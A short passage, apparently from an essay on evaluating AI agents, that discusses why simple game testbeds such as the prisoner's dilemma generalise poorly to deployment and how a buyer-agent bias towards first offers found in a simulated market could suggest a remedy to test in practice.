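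Simple testbeds have the opposite weakness. A mechanism that is strong in isolation may hardly matter in deployment, where agents have other information and other goals. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that is greedy in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and ask whether it would also be greedy in a complex negotiation over resources. Researchers can't tell from the game, nor can they get a failure rate for a deployment by repeating it.

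A testbed result can, however, suggest a change to try in deployment. In the simulated market, buyer agents favoured the first offer. One remedy would be to hold all offers for a minute, then show them to the agent together in random order. If the same bias is costing real customers money, this should improve their agents' purchases. A company could test the change on half of its purchases without building a simulation or knowing how large the bias was in the original one.
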